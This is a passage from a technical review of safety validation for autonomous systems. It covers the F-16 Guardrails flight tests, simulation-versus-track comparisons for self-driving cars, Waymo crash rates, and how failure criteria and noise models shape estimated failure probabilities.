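Here θ is pitch, φ is roll, h is altitude, V is airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The last equation replaces the control surfaces and the air flowing over them with a simple lag, and τ sets its length. The model has no equation for airspeed because the filter doesn't control it.

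By comparison, the benchmark calculates the aerodynamic forces and includes the angle of attack in the climb rate. An aircraft in level flight at 540 ft/s with an angle of attack of 5 degrees has its nose 5 degrees above the horizon. Taken literally, the VISTA model would have that aircraft climbing at 47 ft/s.

Guardrails constantly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, starting from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest safety margin m along that path, such as the distance to an altitude floor, and also checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

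command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βm)

The setting β controls how sharply the filter takes over. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down near the floor, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.2 g. With λ at 0.5, the blended command is 0.85 g. With the wings level, this is less than the 1 g needed for level flight, so the aircraft keeps curving downward. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, and the command reaches 1 g when λ is 0.71. The pilot still has some control at that point, but can no longer steepen the descent.

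The filter enforces the g-force limits differently, by keeping the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. This is enough in the model because a simple lag never overshoots its command.

### What held and what didn't

The filter completed all 14 test points. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the 18,700 ft floor and the 22,700 ft ceiling while the pilot tried to push through each in turn. The filter never took complete control during that test.

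It also kept the aircraft out of restricted airspace marked by a geofence, a virtual boundary. In one test, it turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll toward the boundary. In another, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, where a level turn requires 3.9 g, just below the 4-g limit. The longest test combined the geofence, altitude floor and g-force limits, and the pilot repeatedly tried to violate them for ten minutes.

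When the pilot pulled hard, the commanded load factor stayed within the g-force limits, but the measured value overshot them by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the real actuators, which are much more complicated than the lag in their model. They suggest adding a safety margin to the command or using a better actuator model.

The paper nevertheless says that Guardrails kept the aircraft within the prescribed limits in all tests, which is too generous. An overshoot of a fraction of a g probably did no harm, but those runs would have failed under a strict failure criterion of 4 g.

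The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the blending, because changes in λ quickly shifted control back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A stronger filter would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control, so they chose not to use one. The filter also began acting relatively far from the altitude floor.

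In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter could not predict this because its model leaves out airspeed changes and angle of attack. Increased drag in hard turns, which the model also leaves out, may be part of the cause. Singletary and colleagues suggest that future versions could limit the pitch angle and angle of attack to prevent the speed loss.

Fourteen test points are also too few to show that failures are rare. Even if all fourteen were independent trials and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent at 95 percent confidence. The "floor" was thousands of feet above the actual ground, so a small error would have been harmless. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology, which is another reason to want independent tests.

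### Why a simple model can work in flight but mislead a search

The VISTA tests show that a small model can support a design that works on a real fighter. They also show where to expect errors. The g-force overshoot came from the simplified actuators, and the filter couldn't predict the loss of speed because its model held speed constant. The oscillation, by contrast, came mainly from how the filter was designed to share control. In 2018, Heidlauf and colleagues named sensor and actuator models as possible improvements to their benchmark, and the g-force results support that choice.

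An earlier flight test suggests the same. In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) used a similarly simple model to predict several escape paths for larger aircraft. A Learjet then flew the manoeuvres against simulated terrain. Trombetta recommended controlling the climb angle more precisely and continuing to check the terrain during the escape. Both changes would help when an aircraft doesn't follow its predicted path exactly.

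However, a model that is good enough for a safety filter may not be good enough for failure search. Guardrails repeatedly measures the aircraft's actual state and makes a new prediction from it, so errors in earlier predictions don't build up. A failure search simulates the whole run with no measurements from a real aircraft to correct it. If the simulated actuators respond too quickly, the error affects every part of the recovery. When failures are rare, even a small error in the height lost could greatly change their estimated probability.

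Guardrails is also not a failure-search method. The pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits, but no algorithm searched for the inputs most likely to do so, and nobody compared failures in simulation with failures in flight. The tests therefore provide evidence about aircraft models but don't show whether DiFS, SPAIS or any other search method finds failures that matter on a real F-16.

A more direct test would be to reproduce in flight failures that a search found in simulation, adding the same sensor errors to the autopilot's readings. The VISTA tests suggest this could be done fairly safely, with a virtual floor thousands of feet up in place of the ground. If the aircraft broke through the floor in the same runs as the simulator, that would be good evidence that the search results apply to real aircraft. If it didn't, the recorded flights would help show which part of the model was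 wrong.

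## From the simulated intersection to real roads

Researchers have already searched a simulator for failures and then staged the same situations with a real car, as the previous section suggested for the F-16. The clearest example is from 2020. Driving software has changed a lot since then, but the test design is still useful.

### Simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, on a Lincoln MKZ. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway and then walked on. The team worked at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California, and used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of its streets in a simulator.

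Three numbers defined each test case: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so some near misses also counted as unsafe.

About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues tested seven cases on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three that were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two that were comfortably safe (S1 and S2). They used a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

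| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track, by run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

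Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, while cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe in 1 of 15. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 100. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, although the eight runs of unsafe cases repeat only two situations.

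The recorded data from the track runs suggested why the car failed. Before the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding and going first. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Fremont and colleagues do not give causes for the simulated runs, so even when a test case was unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the car may have failed for different reasons in each.

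Some of the variation arose because the platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand at the end of a countdown. To remove this source of error, the team simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at their worst point, where one unit is a metre of distance or a second of delay. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4 units. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

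### Newer comparisons

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) made a more controlled comparison using a small model car on indoor tracks. It tested both a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a modular system that located obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

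They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer inserts virtual objects into its live sensor data.

| Test | Driving system | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
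| | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With obstacles around the bend, the same simulator made one driving system look worse than it was in reality and the other, a modular system, look better. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The simulator's left turns were also 45 percent too tight. Its right turns were much closer to reality, perhaps because it had been calibrated on right turns.

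The rates come from small numbers of runs with a model car, so they won't carry over to full-size vehicles. The close match between mixed reality and the real track is still encouraging, because mixed reality lets testers run the car without putting real obstacles in its way.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins around and drives off forwards, on a real vehicle. A failed J-turn can end in a rollover, so the real trials are run only in conditions identified as low-risk in simulation. Comparing the simulated and real measurements exposed a defect that neither set revealed alone. However, trials confined to low-risk conditions can't show whether the failures found in simulation would also occur in the real vehicle.

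### False alarms and misses

A simulator can produce false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not occur in reality and waste engineers' time. It can also miss real failures, which leaves dangerous faults in place. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the result of a miss "false confidence".

A failure search produces a list of runs that failed in simulation. Engineers can replay these runs with a real car and discard the false alarms. Replaying the list can't reveal runs that are safe in simulation but fail on the road, and neither can a longer search in the same simulator. To find those, engineers have to replay some of the safe runs too, as Fremont and colleagues did, or observe real driving.

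Even a low miss rate matters because far more runs are safe in simulation than unsafe. About 26 of the 1,294 cases in the track study were unsafe in simulation. If 5 in 8 of those were real failures, the search found about 16. If the miss rate among the other 1,268 cases was 1.3 percent, the search missed about as many. One unsafe run in 15 is too little evidence to tell whether the miss rate is 1 percent or 20 percent.

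Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured both errors on a larger scale by running 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and in a detailed one that stood in for reality. The two simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but nearly all of the agreement was on safe runs. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios failed in both simulators, which is about 4 to 7 percent of those that failed in at least one.

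According to the paper's text, the simple simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but the published precision and recall imply the opposite. A separate check gives clearer evidence that it missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator during a search, and in the detailed simulator 20 percent failed for one system and 16 percent for the other.

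The misses and false alarms made some searches useless. In a scenario where another car cuts into the lane ahead, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each and never found a failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many tests and found 129 failures on average. HighwayEnv resembles the simple simulators in that it also gives the controller the positions of other cars instead of camera images.

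One way to reduce false alarms is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This rule can miss more real failures, because it discards any that only one simulator models correctly. Simulators can also share a mistake, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with physical tests.

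Failure probabilities estimated in simulation have the same weakness. They describe a simulated car in simulated traffic, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that they may understate the real risk. More runs reduce the statistical error but not the difference between the simulator and the road. Direct checks seem to be uncommon, since only eight of the 235 studies in the survey reported pass/fail rates or how often a human had to take over.

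### What the two-car intersection leaves out

In the HighwayEnv intersection, noisy readings of one other car cause the failures. The problem leaves out at least five other sources of failure, so a search there will miss any failure that depends on them:

- Perception from cameras or lidar. Apollo's failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second led to the collision in the track study. Small random errors that change at every time step are a poor imitation of an object disappearing completely.
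- Pedestrians and cyclists. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware, another open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. In one of these failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, but the car braked too late and too gently.
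- The range of ways in which other drivers react. In the same study, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. It failed 55 of 74 cases in which another car merged into the roundabout. HighwayEnv's intruder follows a fixed formula, so it can't represent this variety.
- Software delay. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one participant said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware, where delay becomes important.
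- The road surface. Fremont and colleagues found that their simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

### Crash rates over real miles

Once cars are on public roads, the most direct measure of safety is how often they crash. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares these rates with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most.

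| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, as the HighwayEnv studies do, so the last row includes crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo car. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require and published the data so others can check the results. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figures are strong evidence about Waymo's cars on those roads, but not about other companies'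 cars or other kinds of road.

A perfect record over a short distance can mean very little. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

The same rule gives the 0.18 percent limit for Auto GCAS's 1,670 recoveries in the previous section. Waymo's cars had no crashes causing serious injury or death in three cities:

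| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The upper bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles and only slightly below it in Austin. In Atlanta, the cars have had no serious crashes so far, but their rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

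Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so their rate takes even longer to measure. According to the 2026 survey, showing that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep updating their software, and a major change may require new evidence.

### Why simulation is still necessary

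Crash statistics are available only after the cars are on the road. Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and uses other methods to decide before deployment whether its cars are ready.

Track testing can be done before simulation, but it is slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, running all 1,294 cases on the track would have taken 52 half days and produced about 26 unsafe cases, if the track had the same failure rate as the simulator. If they had instead picked seven cases at random, they would have had a 13 percent chance of including at least one that was unsafe in simulation. The simulator made the track test practical, even though 3 of the 8 runs marked as dangerous in simulation were safe on the track.

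Some tests are also too dangerous to run with people, such as the one in which the Apollo car hit a pedestrian dummy.

Simulation can also find faults that depend on rare timing. Liu and colleagues filled a simulated town with traffic based on recorded human driving, and used importance sampling to make dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common. One fault left Autoware stuck in a roundabout, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it, so finding it was useful even without a track test.

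The same study estimated that Autoware would crash about 3,010 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Before testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues checked that simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones (2.93 versus 3.00 crashes per million miles). This supports the model of the surrounding traffic, but the estimate also depends on whether the simulated Autoware car senses, brakes and steers like a real one, which this comparison doesn't test.

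### When regulators and standards accept simulation

Under current guidance, simulation results can support specific claims if the simulator has been compared with reality. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations, has published guidelines on testing automated driving. According to the 2026 survey, these guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. The intersection studies described earlier made no such comparison, so their failure probabilities would not meet this standard as evidence about a real car.

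Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows the simulated car to have perfect perception, so a good simulation result can support a rating without showing that the car's cameras would detect a pedestrian.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as a sensor system misreading a scene. In its worked example for automatic emergency braking, the system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The calculation divides the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. It then treats unwanted braking as random events with a constant rate, as in the 3/n rule. Before any extra safety factors, a test with no unwanted braking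 would therefore have to cover about three times that average distance to show that the system meets the limit.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, looked for ways to reduce this driving requirement, which becomes impractical as cars become more automated. They found several promising approaches, but all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace tests on real roads.

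## How the failure criterion and the noise model decide the result

A failure probability depends on the controller, the rule for what counts as a failure, and the noise that the experimenters chose. Small changes to the rule or the noise can alter the probability by orders of magnitude. The table compares the four problems as Delecki and colleagues set them up in their 2024 diffusion study.

| Problem | State variables | Disturbance dimension | A run fails if | When the rule applies | Failure probability | Known failure modes |
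|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 100 | It leans more than 30° | Throughout | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Two: falls left or right |
| Intersection | 8 | 96 | The cars come within 0.06 units | Probably throughout | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | No separate ones found |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 400 | It touches down off the pad | Only at landing | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Two: drifts left or right |
| F-16 | 13, or 16 with the controller's integrators | 1,200 | It hits the ground | Probably throughout | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | No separate ones found |

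The intersection's eight variables are each car's position (two numbers), heading and speed. Delecki and colleagues don't state when the failure criterion applies at the intersection or on the F-16, but ignoring a crash in the middle of a run would make little sense.

These problems have low-dimensional states but high-dimensional disturbances. Doubling the length of a pendulum run increases the number of random torques from 100 to 200, while the state still has two variables.

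The method determines whether the number of state variables or the number of dimensions in a whole run matters. With ten intervals per variable, a verification tool that divides the state space into cells needs 100 cells for the pendulum and 10¹⁶ for the F-16 with its integrators. A method that fits one distribution to whole runs has to work in 1,200 dimensions on the F-16. SPAIS avoids this by working one time step at a time.

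### Moving the threshold

As an illustration, consider an idealised pendulum with unlimited torque and a controller that responds in proportion to the error. Suppose random pushes make its angle vary around upright with a standard deviation σ of 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees. Its natural frequency ω₀ is 3 radians per second, so it sways back and forth about once every two seconds. Rice's formula, a standard result on random vibrations, gives the expected number of times that the angle crosses outward past a limit a, on either side, in T seconds:

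expected crossings = 2T × (ω₀/2π) × e^(−a²/2σ²)

When crossings are rare, this number is an upper bound on the failure probability and usually close to it. For a five-second run:

| Failure limit | Expected crossings |
|---|---|
| 20° | 0.069 |
| 0.5 rad (28.6°) | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30° | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 45° | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the same pendulum, controller and noise, raising the limit from 30 to 45 degrees lowers the result by a factor of almost 150,000. Even limits of 0.5 radians and 30 degrees, which look interchangeable, give results that differ by more than a factor of two.

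The pendulums in the failure search studies have weak motors. With Gymnasium's constants, the 30-degree and 45-degree limits both lie beyond the angle at which the motor can no longer overcome gravity, so a pendulum that reaches 30 degrees nearly always reaches 45 within about a third of a second. The two limits would therefore give nearly the same failure probability in a five-second run, apart from a few falls that begin just before the end. The tenfold gap between the two pendulums from 2024 probably comes more from their controllers, noise and run lengths than from their different limits.

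The result also depends on when the failure rule applies. If it applied only at the last instant of the idealised run, the chance of a lean beyond 30 degrees would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, 27 times lower than for the whole run. When the rule applies throughout, doubling the duration doubles the expected number of crossings. The lander touches down only once, so a longer flight doesn't add chances to fail in the same way.

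Warner and colleagues provide real counts for the commercial truck planner. In their test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. They examined 300 runs that DiFS had generated, and the number of failures depends on the rule:

| Rule | Failures | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds | 19 | 6.3% |
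| The vehicles collide | 9 | 3.0% |
| The vehicles collide and Warner and colleagues blame the planner | 5 | 1.7% |

They call the other four collisions unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. That may be too generous to the planner, since earlier braking might have prevented some of them. The required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact.

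### Combining two requirements in one score

A criterion that covers two kinds of failure needs a way to compare them. In their F-16 study, Kruse and colleagues count both ground collisions and stalls. Their robustness score is essentially

min(lowest altitude / 950, (25 − peak angle of attack) / 25)

with altitude in feet and angle of attack in degrees. The divisor of 950 is the starting altitude. Two invented runs illustrate how much depends on it:

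| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest altitude | 95 ft | 500 ft |
| Peak angle of attack | 15° | 20° |
| Score with altitude divided by 950 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score with altitude divided by 300 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

With the original divisor, run A is closer to failure, so a guided search would favour runs like it and move toward ground collisions. With a divisor of 300, run B is closer, so the search would move toward stalls.

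The same runs fail under either choice, because a score of zero means the same thing in both cases. Plain simulation would therefore give the same failure probability. The cross-entropy method might not, because it refits its proposal to the lowest-scoring fifth of each batch. If those runs are all near-stalls, later batches may contain no ground collisions. The full mixtures in the study found only stalls, but the divisor can't be the whole explanation, since the low-rank mixtures used the same score and found both stalls and ground collisions.

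Kruse and colleagues' printed formula uses the minimum angle of attack instead of the maximum. Taken literally, it would count a stall only if the angle stayed at 25 degrees or more throughout the run. This is probably a misprint, because their text defines a stall as reaching 25 degrees, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In one of their examples, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The standard score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 60, the two terms are 1,500 and 40, so the score is 1,500 and a small change in speed does not affect it. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour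 would make the first term 60 times larger without changing the second.

The paper's solution is to search on one requirement at a time instead of combining the two terms. The search tries both requirements and favours the one on which it has made more progress, measured relative to the size of that requirement's own earlier scores. In the paper's experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to this method.

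A simpler remedy is to remove the units by dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must stay beyond position 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and keep its battery above 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6 with the battery at 31, both margins are 1, so the two requirements look equally close to failing. Dividing by the ranges gives 0.1 for the position and 0.01 for the battery, which shows that the battery is closer to its limit.

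*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) goes further and rescales the whole score to between 0 and 1, using a range it calculates for each run. A run exactly on the limit can also score 0, so a researcher still needs the original rule to decide whether the run passed.

Operating bounds are better than raw units, but they don't account for how easily noise can erase each margin. For the F-16, dividing each margin by the amount it normally varies between runs might be better. If the lowest altitude typically varied by 50 ft and the peak angle of attack by 1 degree, run A would be 1.9 typical variations from a ground collision, while run B would be 5 from a stall. Run A would then be closer to failure on a scale related to the probability of failure.

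Similar choices arise when a search has to balance closeness to failure against likelihood. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes a common objective for the search to minimise, c(X) − λp(X), where c(X) measures how far a run X stayed from failure, p(X) is the run's probability density, and λ sets the weight given to that density.

In Warner and colleagues' adaptive stress testing of the truck planner, 45 percent of runs failed when the penalty for a run without a collision was 500, with an average log-probability of −2,465. At a penalty of 10,000, 96 percent failed, but the average log-probability dropped to −5,360, so the disturbances were far less plausible. Results for penalties in between don't follow a smooth trend, and each setting had only 300 training runs, so the exact figures are noisy.

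### Errors that persist

The lander's sensor noise has a variance of 0.31 at each of 200 time steps, and each error is independent of the one before. A third illustration keeps the size of the errors fixed and changes only how long they last. If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically with time, the variance of the average of n errors is roughly

(0.31/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

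as long as n is large and ρ is not too close to 1. The table gives the chance that the average error over the run is 0.2 or more in one chosen direction.

| Correlation between successive errors | Chance that the average is at least 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 1 (constant bias) | 0.36 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between errors at consecutive time steps makes a large average error about 11 times more likely than with independent noise. A correlation of 0.9 makes it about 600,000 times more likely. The lander's simulator takes 50 steps per second, so at a correlation of 0.9 an error fades to about a third of its size in a fifth of a second. A real sensor could easily have errors that last that long.

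The diffusion study found lander failures caused by a constant offset, which is a rare coincidence under independent noise but normal with a misaligned sensor. If the lander always flew exactly to where its position reading placed the centre of the pad, a bias that was constant within each run and had a variance of 0.31 across runs would make it miss the pad in about 65 percent of runs. The search therefore found a real weakness, but an estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ would badly understate the risk for a spacecraft whose sensors can be misaligned.

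The drifting sensors in the F-16 study by Kruse and colleagues are a step toward this kind of noise. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a constant offset to the errors in a system's estimate of its own state, but does so to test whether its checks can detect that the system is now outside the conditions the verified model covers.

Independence also makes the result depend on the simulator's time step. Suppose a researcher halves the pendulum's time step without changing the length of the run or the variance of each random torque. There are now 200 torques instead of 100, and they cancel out more, so the standard deviation of the average torque falls by a factor of 1.4. If failure depended only on the average torque, the failure probability would drop from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. To keep the physical disturbance the same,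 the researcher would have to double the variance of each torque. A study therefore needs to report the time step along with the noise level.

Driving simulations show the importance of persistent errors more directly. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which a car intermittently lost sight of the vehicle it was following. More frequent detection reduced collisions, but only until the car detected the vehicle about 75 percent of the time. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short. Independent noise at every step makes long gaps extremely rare, so it largely removes the errors that matter most.

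### Measured noise and assumed noise

The noise in the four problems is assumed rather than measured. At the four-way intersection, Wang and colleagues chose a level that produced a workable number of failures. Warner and colleagues had a better reason for not measuring their truck's sensors. They treat the noise model as a specification of the largest errors the perception system may make. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, it allows errors along the road with a standard deviation of 2 m. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets the specification as it was in simulation.

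The argument works for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 m, their average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A sensor that is always wrong by 0.5 m is well within the specification at every step, but the noise model would produce an average error at least that large over 100 steps in only about one run in 80. A specification of this kind would need to limit persistent errors separately.

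Researchers measure the noise by comparing what a system perceived with what was there. *PEM* (2023), short for "perception error model", describes earlier work in which researchers used drones to record the true positions of objects and compared them with the output of a lidar-based system. *PEM* itself models the sensors and the software that interprets their data as a single unit, so its errors are the ones that reach the car's planner. The intersection studies add their noise at the same point.

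In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one racing-car planner with both assumed and data-based noise. For the data-based noise, they used recorded laps of the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit to measure how far the car's speed and rotation at each step differed from their model's prediction. These errors depend on the car's state and its last five control inputs. The planner attempted 50 half laps under each kind of noise.

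| Noise | Half laps completed safely |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Independent Gaussian | 92% |
| Based on data | 76% |

The failure rate was three times as high with data-based noise as with Gaussian noise, although the planner and the track were the same. The type of noise may not explain the whole difference, because the data-based setting also included errors in the perceived track boundary, which the paper doesn't mention for the Gaussian setting. The paper also doesn't show that the two kinds of noise were equally large overall. With only 50 attempts each, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The result is still a good reason not to assume that Gaussian noise is a harmless simplification.

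Cherenson and colleagues also built a data-based noise model for an F-16 flying through a canyon. They disturbed the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, rather than the sensor readings, using errors from similar flight conditions. A failure search with this model could find problems that sensor noise would not reveal, such as a manoeuvre in which the aerodynamic model is unreliable. However, the data came from a flight simulator, just as the laps came from a racing game, so both datasets show how one model differs from a more detailed one, but not how either model differs from a real vehicle.

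For real roads, much of the necessary data is still missing. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a model for estimating accident rates at intersections, but acknowledges that how to estimate its parameters reliably is an open question. The researchers made initial estimates for some parameters and expect that data from manufacturers' fleets could supply others. In the meantime, they suggest varying the parameters to see which affect the accident rate most and would therefore be most worth measuring better.

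### What a failure probability belongs to

The controller still matters a great deal. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues also tested the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple formula from the intersection studies. It collided in 40.1 percent of plain simulation runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions. But in the June 2025 intersection study, an ego car using the same model collided in only about 0.02 percent of runs, averaged over the four directions. The formula's settings may have differed, but much of this roughly 1,800-fold gap must come from the traffic situation and the noise.

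A reported failure probability therefore depends on the failure criterion and the noise model as much as on the controller. It is reasonable to compare two controllers under the same criterion and noise, although their ranking could change under different noise. Failure probabilities from two studies with different criteria or noise are very weak evidence of which controller is safer.

When the true noise is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues offer a way to allow for it. They assume that each disturbance sequence from the true distribution can be paired with one from the assumed distribution that is at most a distance β away. They also need a number L that limits how much the robustness can change for each unit of change in the disturbances. Then

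true failure probability ≤ assumed probability that robustness is at most Lβ

The tester counts near misses as failures. Any run that truly fails is paired with a run from the assumed distribution that comes within Lβ of failing, so this count can't be too low, apart from sampling error.

In the toy example from the start, x is a standard normal number, a run fails when the magnitude of x is 3 or more, and L is 1. If the true distribution might be off by as much as 0.2, the tester counts every run where the magnitude is at least 2.8 as a failure. This raises the computed failure probability from 0.0027 to 0.0051, which is an upper bound for every distribution within that distance.

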